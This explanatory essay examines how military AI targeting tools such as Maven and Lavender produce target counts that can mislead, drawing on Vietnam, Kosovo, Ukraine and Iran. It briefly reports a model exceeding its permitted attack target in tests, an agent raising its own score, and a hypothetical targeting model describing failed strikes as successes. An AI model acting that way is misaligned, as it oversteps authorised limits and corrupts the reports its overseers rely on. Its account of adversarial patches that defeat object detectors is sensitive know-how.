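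OpenAI has since tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without the safeguards used in its public version. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

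### Ranking targets, tuning to the score and raising it

How much of this applies to targeting depends on what the software can do and how people respond to it. A classifier that only ranks targets cannot act on its own score, but errors will still collect at the top of its list, as they do when choosing by any imperfect measure. Military planners have relied on such scores before, including the hamlet grades. Neither the arithmetic nor the chatbot experiments can show how far the top of a modern target list falls short, so that has to be measured.

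The problem grows when an organisation tunes its work to the classifier's output. Suppose analysts can easily confirm damage in open country but seldom in towns, and developers retrain the software on confirmed strikes. The software will come to rank targets in open country higher, regardless of their military value, because more of the confirmed strikes in its training data happened there. Officers who want a good record may then send it more reports from open country.

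In Vietnam, soldiers changed their work to suit the body count, and bombing lowered the hamlet grades used to guide it. For software that learns from data, the evidence comes mostly from civilian life. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes essay-marking programs, used in at least 22 American states, that gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. It also describes how English hospitals responded to a target for emergency department waiting times. Some cancelled operations to free staff, and some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 percent of patients said they had been.

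A test on old data can miss such effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the program shows. They compared 100,000 settings, using a test that underestimated the shift. The setting that looked best scored 61,099 on the test but 986 in simulated use, where another setting would have scored 56,539. The correlation between test scores and scores in simulated use was 0.8. This is a toy model with numbers its designers chose, but targeting software also changes what it measures, because people move after a strike.

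A different problem arises when an agent acts to raise its own score. This requires a score to pursue, tools that can affect it, and some gap between the score and the goal. Researchers have shown such behaviour in benchmarks and training, and in the Hugging Face attack it reached outside a test. None of these cases involved a military targeting system, so the risk there is an inference, and the closest military evidence is still the body count in Vietnam.

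The inference becomes stronger as developers give military software more to do. A program that recommends a strike but leaves the damage assessment to someone else can do little to influence that assessment. If the program also drafted the damage report, and its developers used those reports to train it, it could get a better score by describing a failed strike as a success.

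## What present-day targeting software produces and what gets counted

The Maven Smart System already helps with almost every step between a sensor and a strike. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, and they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials presented that total as a sign of success. In May, a month after the ceasefire, US intelligence estimated that Iran still had about 70 percent of its pre-war missiles. The best-known figures for this kind of software measure how fast people can choose and attack targets, not whether the targets were the right ones or what the attacks achieved.

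### From a camera to a strike

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video. Google, its first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. Much of the system is secret, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what software of this kind does, using Maven as the main model.

If a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a tunnel in Iran after dark, a drone might film it, a radar might track it, and an antenna might pick up its crew's radio. Maven starts by combining such feeds. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay by the defence analyst John Arquilla, counts nine major sensor systems, including video, radar and intercepted signals. Systems like Maven can also take in written intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather data and social media.

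Image-recognition models then search the video and mark anything that looks like a launcher. The sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail also flagged possible targets, but a model suggests what the object is as well.

Planners next decide which detections to nominate for attack. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets, while Claude, Anthropic's language model, helps planners sort the information and set priorities. The software can also suggest which unit is best able to attack. Choosing a unit is simpler for artillery than for aircraft, because planners normally need 72 hours to coordinate a day's planes and crews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose new AI tools to shorten that process.

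An officer then approves or rejects the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. After approval, software can format the order and send it to the unit. At this point the system has records of a time, a place, a label and an order, but no evidence of what the bomb did.

The label can also be correct and still not justify an attack, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the men inside were three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and he lost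 his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

### Why most alerts can be false

Almost nothing that a camera sees over a whole country is a military target, and this makes even good software unreliable. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is a target. The software detects 95 percent of the targets and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of everything else. Out of 100,000 objects, it would flag these:

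| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All objects | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The software classifies 99 percent of the objects correctly, but only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9 percent, are correct. That share would still be about 9 percent if the software found every target. Cutting false alarms by 90 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

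The result also depends on where people use the software. Where 1 object in 10 is a target, the same program would be right 91 percent of the time. A developer who tests it on footage full of tanks could honestly report that figure to a buyer who plans to search farmland.

Maven's designers sensibly address this problem by combining sources. If a second sensor with the same error rates checks all 1,094 flags, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, about 90 real targets and 10 false ones remain, so 90 percent of the remaining flags are right. But if half of the false alarms come from objects that both sensors misidentify, such as a farm truck with a long tank on the back, about 505 false flags survive the second check, and only 15 percent of the remaining flags are right. A planner who sees that two sources agree needs to know whether they could both be wrong for the same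 reason.

The first Maven models did much worse than the invented software. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that puts their detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 percent. Low detection accuracy could mean that the models missed most targets or that most of their flags were wrong, and these faults have very different consequences. The figures are years old, so they are weak evidence about the models the military used in Iran.

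### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that by 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They now treat "20 do the work of 2,000" as a standard that AI could reach in other military tasks, such as supplying ammunition.

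The comparison measures labour. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each target received one-hundredth as much human work in 2022 as in 2003. Some of that saving is surely harmless, because software like Maven passes information directly between systems and officers no longer need to retype coordinates. But the ratio does not distinguish time saved on retyping from time saved on considering whether a building was still a barracks. The ratio would also be the same if the team of 20 had made twice as many mistakes as the team of 2,000.

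The ratio may also reflect other changes, since sensors and communications improved over those 19 years too. It is for a headquarters that directed artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider air strikes significantly more complex to plan. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much labour Maven saved in Iran, where aircraft did much of the bombing.

### Counting targets in Iran

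More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), gives a total of 13,000 after one month. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 covered 38 days, or about 340 targets a day. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus.

The first day's total is weaker evidence of Maven's speed than it seems. If air strikes normally take 72 hours to plan, officers had probably chosen most of those targets before the war began. The "dynamic" targets, which appeared during the fighting, are a better test. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there were more than 4,000 of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon brass tout destruction of Iran's drone arsenal* (2026). But this count does not show how long each attack took or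 how many of the targets crews would have hit without Maven.

What counts as one target varies. Caine said that American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 "C2 nodes", the sites that commanders use to control their forces. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a node might be a military headquarters or a radio relay tower. Destroying twenty towers therefore adds twenty times as much to the total as destroying one headquarters.

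O'Connor writes that in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. The list could include only targets that American intelligence had found and thought worth hitting, so it could run out while Iran still had hidden missiles. The analysts at Task Force Alpha had a similar problem with roads that had no sensors.

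Some counts may have been accurate and still misleading. Caine said that more than 90 percent of Iran's regular fleet was at the bottom of the sea. But the separate navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps is mostly responsible for harassing ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues' CNN report, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, quoted a source familiar with US intelligence who said that this navy still had about half of its capabilities in early April. In November the strait was still effectively under blockade. If the goal was to keep oil moving, the share of the regular fleet sunk was a poor proxy for how much of the threat to shipping had been removed.

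### Launchers destroyed, buried or intact

The widest gaps between public claims and intelligence estimates concerned missiles. The Daily Beast quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying on 8 April that Iran's missile programme was "functionally destroyed". Officials who had seen the intelligence gave reporters a different account. Britzky and colleagues published one estimate shortly before the ceasefire, Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported another a few days after it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed a third in May. The most recent estimate is in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

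| Date | Public claim | Intelligence estimate | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Trump: "very few" launchers left | About half of launchers intact, perhaps including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| 8–11 April | Hegseth: launchers and stockpiles "decimated" | More than half of launchers destroyed or blocked; about half of missiles left | Kyiv Post |
| Early May | Trump: 18 or 19 percent of missiles left | About 75 percent of mobile launchers and 70 percent of missiles left | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
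| November | | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half the pre-war stock | The Jerusalem Post |

Part of the disagreement came from definitions. In early April, Israeli officials thought that only 20 to 25 percent of Iran's launchers were operational, because they left out those that bombing had trapped in tunnels and caves. The American estimate was about 50 percent, and the two could both have been right. The Israeli figure is the better guide to how many missiles Iran could fire immediately, and the American figure is more useful for estimating what it might fire after a few weeks of digging.

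Digging cannot account for the whole May estimate, though. If Iran had recovered every buried launcher, it would have had about 50 of the original 100, but the estimate implies about 75. The difference must come from repairs, new launchers or an error in one of the two estimates. An American official said that Iran had reopened almost all of its underground stores, repaired some damaged missiles and finished others that were nearly complete when the war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait.

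*Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, concludes from the assessments that Trump and his advisers had overestimated how much damage the military could do to the missile sites. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) explains that Iran had spent decades building deep and redundant tunnels, which made a full damage assessment nearly impossible during the campaign. Camera images can confirm that a bomb closed a tunnel entrance but cannot show the launchers inside.

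The intelligence estimates could be wrong too. They reached the public through anonymous officials, and the Pentagon's spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong". Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be extremely low-confidence even when analysts have all the classified information. But the estimates all differ from the public claims in the same direction.

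The claims about Iran's factories look even worse. Caine said that the United States and its partners had attacked about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories, and Hegseth said that Iran could "no longer build missiles". By November, according to an intelligence estimate first reported by Bloomberg, Iran could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month. In April, Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute, had warned about drones, which are simpler to make than ballistic missiles, that hitting every known factory is different from destroying the ability to build.

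Officials also relied on the number of missiles Iran fired. On 19 March Hegseth said that ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent. The drop was a real improvement for the people under attack, and launches were a better measure than the number of targets hit. But they were a weaker measure of what Iran had left, because a commander who hides his launchers to save them also fires less. On 31 March Hegseth said that the previous 24 hours had seen the fewest launches of the war, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to administration officials, there had been periods with fewer launches on 14, 15 and 22 March.

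Grieco called damage assessment "one of the hardest intelligence problems there is" and said that early claims are almost always too optimistic. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, for example, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, but according to Just Security, a team on the ground later confirmed 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed. As with the truck claims in Laos, it was easier to confirm a hit than to determine the damage it had done.

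### Whether speed and scale helped

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Their output does not show whether striking more targets, faster, leads to victory. He thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory.

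Defenders of speed have a strong argument for some targets. Iranian crews had some success at firing and then moving their launchers. If a crew drives back into its tunnel ten minutes after firing, an attack that takes thirty minutes to arrange will arrive too late, however careful the analysis behind it. An attack that takes five minutes has a chance of hitting the launcher.

Speed can also save lives on the attacking side. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is a much better measure than the number of targets, because a pilot flying towards a missile battery needs the warning quickly. But it doesn't measure how many warnings were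 correct.

Brennan also cites Cooper's view that the campaign met its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Whether it succeeded depends on the objective. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and sank most of the regular navy, but they did not remove the government, and Khamenei's son succeeded him.

Feldstein criticizes how leaders used the totals, and the evidence from Iran supports him. Thousands of strikes did not stop Iran from keeping a large missile force or closing the strait. But this does not show that a slower campaign would have achieved more. Arquilla argues that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, even with AI. If he is right, the main mistake was expecting bombing to achieve the political goal, and Maven only sped up the bombing.

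Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, focuses on what happens after a strike. In the same Newsweek article, he said the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He argued that without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools make things better or worse.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A November 2026 study tried to make such a check from outside. The military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, had records of alleged American strikes there. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, for Airwars and The Intercept. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, presents the same work for The Intercept's readers.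 Bot Mutiny's summary gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and the other 19 were due to a higher rate of 0.52 deaths per strike. That higher rate is uncertain because the comparison rests on few incidents, about nine in the earlier period (one in seven of 64 strikes) and about 31 in the later one (one in five of 153). A few more or fewer incidents would change it considerably.

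The larger number of strikes fits Maven's purpose, which includes finding more targets and attacking them sooner, but several other changes could each have increased both strikes and deaths without any AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

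Part of the apparent increase could also come from a change in who recorded the strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the later period runs to the end of that year.

To separate Maven's effect from the others, Shabibi would have needed to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept article says that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible", and that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers anyone who claims that Maven has already protected civilians, including Palantir, which told the journalists that its technology is critical to protecting them. But it doesn't show that Maven increased the harm, because deaths might have risen even more without it.

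The military may not always know what part AI played in a strike. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said machine learning had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. One of those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When journalists looked into the AI's role, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026).

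Official casualty figures would not have settled the matter in Somalia. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in one 2018 strike, in more than a decade of operations there. The command has since stopped publishing its estimates. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by early December, but the command gave no figures for civilian harm.

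### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used two systems in Gaza that produced very large numbers of targets. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups. Georgia Tech classifies both as decision-support systems. Most of what the public knows about how officers used the systems comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources who spoke to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call.

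Part of Gospel's appeal from the start was the number of targets it could produce. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that the new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. Later that year, an intelligence source told the two outlets that staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Officers who worked with Lavender also described constant pressure to supply more targets. Such pressure can have much the same effect as a quota, even if nobody sets one.

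In April 2024 six intelligence officers told the same outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent had a connection to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

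If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such connection. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The 90 percent is the share of flags that were correct, which was only 9 percent in the earlier example. To reach 90 percent, Lavender must have produced very few false alarms. It reportedly drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would be about one for every 600 residents. A developer could describe that as an error rate below 0.2 percent, but it would still put thousands of the wrong people on a list of suspected militants.

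The sample may also have understated the errors. Staff presumably checked the names against intelligence similar to what Lavender had used, so they would have missed any mistake that appeared in both. A connection to Hamas also did not necessarily mean a role in its armed wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and police. Lavender gave each person a score, so officers could get more names by accepting lower scores, and the additional names would probably include a larger share of mistakes.

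The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes.

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. A database that combines many sources can also score people, and readers cannot tell from a rule requiring independent checks how long an officer spends on them. The main dispute is over what officers actually did. The sources had direct experience but were few and anonymous. Outsiders cannot check the accuracy figure without the sample behind it.

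In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on large quantities of intercepted Palestinian conversations, which would let officers ask questions about the people the unit monitored. In August 2025 the same outlets published figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database of militants. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, equal to 17 percent of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health authorities had counted by then.

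The database could not include fighters whom Israeli intelligence had never identified, so the true share of fighters among the dead was probably higher. The database also did not show which deaths followed a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say which ones. Israeli officials had said publicly that as many as 20,000 fighters were dead, more than twice the number their own analysts could name.

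## How adversaries deceive sensors and recognition software

Iran protected many of its missile launchers by hiding them in tunnels. An enemy can also defeat sensors by imitating targets, overloading the people and machines searching for them, or exploiting the searchers' routines. Imitation is especially misleading for a commander who judges progress by targets destroyed, because every decoy his forces bomb adds one to the total. Good evidence shows that the North Vietnamese hid from aircraft in Laos and exploited flight schedules, but much less evidence supports the famous stories of soldiers fooling sensors with tape recorders and urine.

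### What soldiers on the Trail knew about the sensors

According to Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, whose account Nalty reports, the North Vietnamese believed they could tell when an aircraft was dropping sensors. The pilot dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run, and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers who had seen roughly where it landed could look for it, then destroy it or avoid it.

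*Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* (Shields, 1971), an Air Force study written during the war, summarises interrogations of prisoners and defectors. They said that staff at way stations told soldiers heading south what sensors looked like and how to disable them. In suspect areas the soldiers walked slowly, whispered only important messages, and cut sticks for their fires instead of breaking them. At each campsite they searched the ground and the trees for sensors. They burned any they found, stabbed them with a bayonet, or turned them upside down and jammed their antennae into the soil.

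The witnesses only partly understood the equipment. Sensors switched themselves off when tilted far enough, so soldiers did not need to burn them or use a bayonet. Whispering did not protect them from the most common sensor, which detected ground vibrations. Soldiers could still break sensors without understanding how they worked. All the witnesses had travelled on foot, so Shields could not judge how much the truck crews knew.

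American recordings confirm that soldiers removed some sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tape that the Air Force played for a Senate committee, in which a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches, then screamed as the tree fell on them. On another recording, a North Vietnamese sergeant ordered a soldier up a tree to fetch a sensor's parachute because he wanted to give his girlfriend the material for a dress.

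The evidence that soldiers tricked the sensors is much weaker. The same magazine article repeats stories of animals herded along the Trail and buckets of urine hung from branches, but cites no source. Rosenau writes that the soldiers apparently used recorded truck noise and bags of urine, citing two American books. Nalty suggests only that they might have played recordings of trucks, and his note cites three books but no North Vietnamese document.

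Neither trick appears in Shields's summary of the interrogations or in *Cuộc chiến tranh ngăn chặn bằng công nghệ cao của Mỹ* (Hoàng and Trương, 2026), a Vietnamese article on the American campaign. The article does note that some American sensors responded to the smell of sweat and urine. The tricks' absence from both sources does not disprove the stories, since the article is short and the prisoners had not worked with trucks.

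A tape recorder would have imitated a convoy poorly, because real trucks set off a string of sensors in turn, and many detected ground vibration rather than sound. A recording might have fooled a single microphone, such as those the Americans used to look for truck parks.

### Covered roads and predictable aircraft

North Vietnamese and American accounts of the hidden roads agree. Work crews wove treetops together, replanted trees and shrubs, and hung fresh branches and even potted plants over the road. Rosenau cites a North Vietnamese figure of nearly 2,000 miles of camouflaged route by the end of the war. That was about a sixth of the network, but a driver needed only one covered route. Nalty writes that by January 1973 a truck could travel the length of the Trail under cover, except where it forded a stream or crossed a bridge built just below the water's surface.

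Hoàng and Trương credit these covered roads with neutralising the AC-130 gunship, which anti-aircraft crews then learned to shoot down. They argue that the gunship's defeat in March 1972 forced the Americans to end the campaign. Nalty explains the timing more convincingly by noting that North Vietnam invaded the South that month and the Americans needed the aircraft elsewhere. But he agrees that missiles had driven gunships away from the busiest parts of the Trail during the last dry season.

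Hiding lowers the number of detections, so a headquarters may think that traffic has fallen. It can also make the hidden equipment less effective, which the count doesn't measure. Puchalla's *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia*, a CIA journal article based on aerial photographs, describes North Vietnamese radars in woods and villages, sometimes with canvas or netting over their antennas. A radar usually works best on high ground with a clear horizon, so the bombing had probably made some radars less useful without hitting them. A count of destroyed radars would not include this effect.

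In the 1971–72 season, North Vietnamese convoys also took advantage of American flight schedules by driving in the few hours between the day aircraft's departure and the gunships' arrival. Day aircraft usually returned to base late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts, so that one shift could brief the next. The black-painted gunships stayed away from heavily defended areas until dark, because gunners could see them against the evening light and dusk interfered with the planes' heat sensors.

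According to Hoàng and Trương, the gunships usually attacked near the border passes in the early evening and moved south after midnight, following the trucks. Colonel William Skliar, who ran Seventh Air Force's tactical control centre in 1970–71, complained that aircraft also bombed essentially the same stretches of road every dry season. He said these "static tactics" let the enemy know where to put repair crews and guns.

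A predictable patrol schedule can make changes in truck counts misleading even if every report is accurate. Suppose aircraft patrol from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. and their crews see 100 trucks a night. If 40 drivers start leaving at 6 p.m. and are under cover by 8 p.m., the crews will see only 60. The patrols will seem to have cut traffic by 40 percent, though just as many trucks are getting through. A few patrols at random times would reveal the change, but would inconvenience the ground crews.

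### Fake targets and fake damage

Puchalla's photographs show how much effort North Vietnam put into decoys. Its soldiers built fake anti-aircraft guns out of wooden frames and poles, and set up dummy missiles, some of them inflatable. In October 1967, photo interpreters spotted what looked like a workshop for dummy aircraft at an airfield in Hanoi.

How convincing a decoy had to be depended on who was looking at it. Puchalla explains that a crude copy might distract a pilot flying past at high speed, but fooling a photo interpreter took an excellent copy, along with the vehicles, tracks and other signs that normally surround the real thing. Interpreters spotted some well-made dummy jets at Hoa Lac airfield because the jets' proportions did not fit their shelters.

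The North Vietnamese also faked damage. At Hoa Lac they painted bomb craters on the runway, presumably to make the Americans think it was already out of use, but interpreters noticed that the craters had no shadows or depth. In August 1964, North Vietnamese naval crews under air attack lit smoke pots to make pilots think their boats were already burning. Puchalla judges from photographs that this was "quite successful".

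Rosenau writes that the North Vietnamese scattered petrol-soaked rags on the Trail so that pilots would believe they had hit something. Nobody knows how many claims came from burning rags, but such fires could have imitated the evidence the Air Force trusted most. Even the stricter counting rule of May 1971 would not have excluded a convincing one.

Puchalla's collection is unavoidably biased because interpreters could include only the decoys they recognised. The most convincing ones may still be recorded as real guns and aircraft.

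A fake target attracts bombs and fake damage stops them, but both can raise the number of reported successes. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the enemy supplying what the attacker counts. Suppose an attacker has 60 bombs that never miss, the enemy has 100 real launchers, and the attacker cannot tell a launcher from a decoy. On average, the results are:

| Decoys | Hits reported | Real launchers hit | Decoys hit |
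|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The attacker reports 60 hits every time. With 100 decoys, he thinks 40 launchers are left, but there are 70.

If an attacker has plenty of bombs, decoys can make the campaign look more successful. Suppose he finds and hits 30 of 100 well-hidden launchers and 90 of 100 decoys standing in the open. He reports 120 hits instead of 30, without destroying any more launchers. A hit count larger than the enemy's known stock is a warning sign, as it was with the trucks in Laos.

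### Too many signals to check

An enemy can overload a system with false alerts without convincing anyone that a particular one is real. Suppose analysts can check 100 alerts a night and usually receive 100, of which 50 are real. If the enemy adds 400 false alerts and the analysts choose at random, they will check only about 10 of the real ones. The fivefold rise in alerts may look like more enemy activity or a better sensor.

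American planners knew in 1966 that an enemy could jam the radio link between the sensors and the relay aircraft. Protecting the link would have delayed the project, so they accepted the risk. As late as September 1971, Task Force Alpha reported that the North Vietnamese had never tried to jam it. The Americans sometimes jammed it themselves accidentally. On 7 October 1970, interference disrupted the signals for 90 minutes. Investigators later found that 29 similar incidents tended to coincide with jamming by B-52s and their escorts, which were trying to blind North Vietnamese missile radars on nearby frequencies. The Air Force moved the seven most vulnerable channels. Shields describes the total loss of data as small.

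Ordinary battle noise may have been a bigger problem. In June 1972 the Air Force began dropping microphones around the city of Hue to locate North Vietnamese guns by their sound. Its development command had warned that nobody had tested the technique in battle noise. By late September the Air Force had planted more than 700 sensors, at an estimated cost of $5.2 million. According to Nalty, the data and visual observation together led to 204 air strikes and unconfirmed claims of seven guns destroyed or damaged. Task Force Alpha could not prove that the sensors had led directly to the destruction of any gun. Spacing and location errors may also have contributed, so the poor results are not clear evidence that noise overloaded the sensors.

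### The dispute over Kosovo

Serbian forces used many of the same tricks in 1999, when NATO bombed them for 78 days to force them out of Kosovo. They made fake artillery pieces from black logs and old truck wheels. They also protected a bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river about 300 yards away, and NATO aircraft attacked the fake bridge repeatedly.

NATO's final count listed 26 tanks as completely destroyed, but in May 2000 Newsweek reported that Air Force investigators searching on the ground had found only 14. They found evidence for just 58 of the 744 strikes on vehicles and guns that NATO counted as confirmed. The Air Force replied that the search for wrecks was only one stage of the assessment, which also used cockpit video, aerial photographs and witnesses.

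That reply was reasonable, because the Serbs had time to tow away damaged tanks before investigators arrived. An empty field could mean that they had removed a wreck or that the pilot had never hit a tank. But the wartime claim of about 120 destroyed tanks was too high even by NATO's final figures. None of these totals shows how much of the gap decoys caused, since crews could also miss a tank or hit the same one twice.

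### Decoys in Ukraine and Iran

Decoys have become more attractive as armies have learned to attack faster. In the US Army article *Like Moths to a False Flame*, Captain Dolan (2025) observes that detection in Ukraine often leads to immediate attack, because armies now quickly link drones, intercepted signals and satellite images to their weapons. Dolan sees deception as part of the answer. An army that attacks within minutes has little chance to notice that a decoy launcher never moves or fires, as it might if it watched for a day.

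In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. Some of those claims may have been propaganda, but a Russian drone operator who filmed a missile hitting a wooden copy could have honestly reported that it destroyed a real launcher. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in 2023 that its copy of a multimillion-dollar American howitzer, made partly from old pipes, cost less than $1,000.

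Russia has used decoys to overload Ukraine's air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending. Decoys can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose Russia sends 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and Ukraine stops all the decoys but only 30 of the armed drones. Ukraine can truthfully report stopping 80 percent of the drones, though 40 percent of the armed ones get through.

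The firmest evidence from Iran is about hiding weapons. The intelligence estimates that reached the press in 2026 covered launchers and missiles that were intact, buried or destroyed, but not the number or price of decoys. It is therefore unclear how many of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck were fakes. If many were, the total overstated the damage even more than the surviving missiles suggest.

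### Misleading image-recognition software

A wooden launcher can fool a person as well as a machine. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered so that recognition software misreads it, often through changes a person would barely notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a recognition program's output. A simple program might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and label the picture "launcher" if the total is above zero. Suppose the picture has a million pixels, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a photograph of a real launcher scores 5. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, or 1 percent of the full brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score. The total falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10, to −5, so the program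 no longer labels the picture "launcher".

If the same small changes were made in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. A developer could therefore test the software on thousands of grainy photographs and conclude it was very reliable. Real image-recognition models are far more complicated but have a similar weakness.

An enemy in the field cannot edit the pixels in a drone's camera, so he has to change the object. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by adding a computer-designed patterned patch to aerial pictures of planes. A patch covering only a small part of a plane could prevent the software from detecting the plane. In 2022, Du and colleagues printed patches, placed them on or around real cars and filmed from above. The patches significantly reduced the software's ability to detect the cars.

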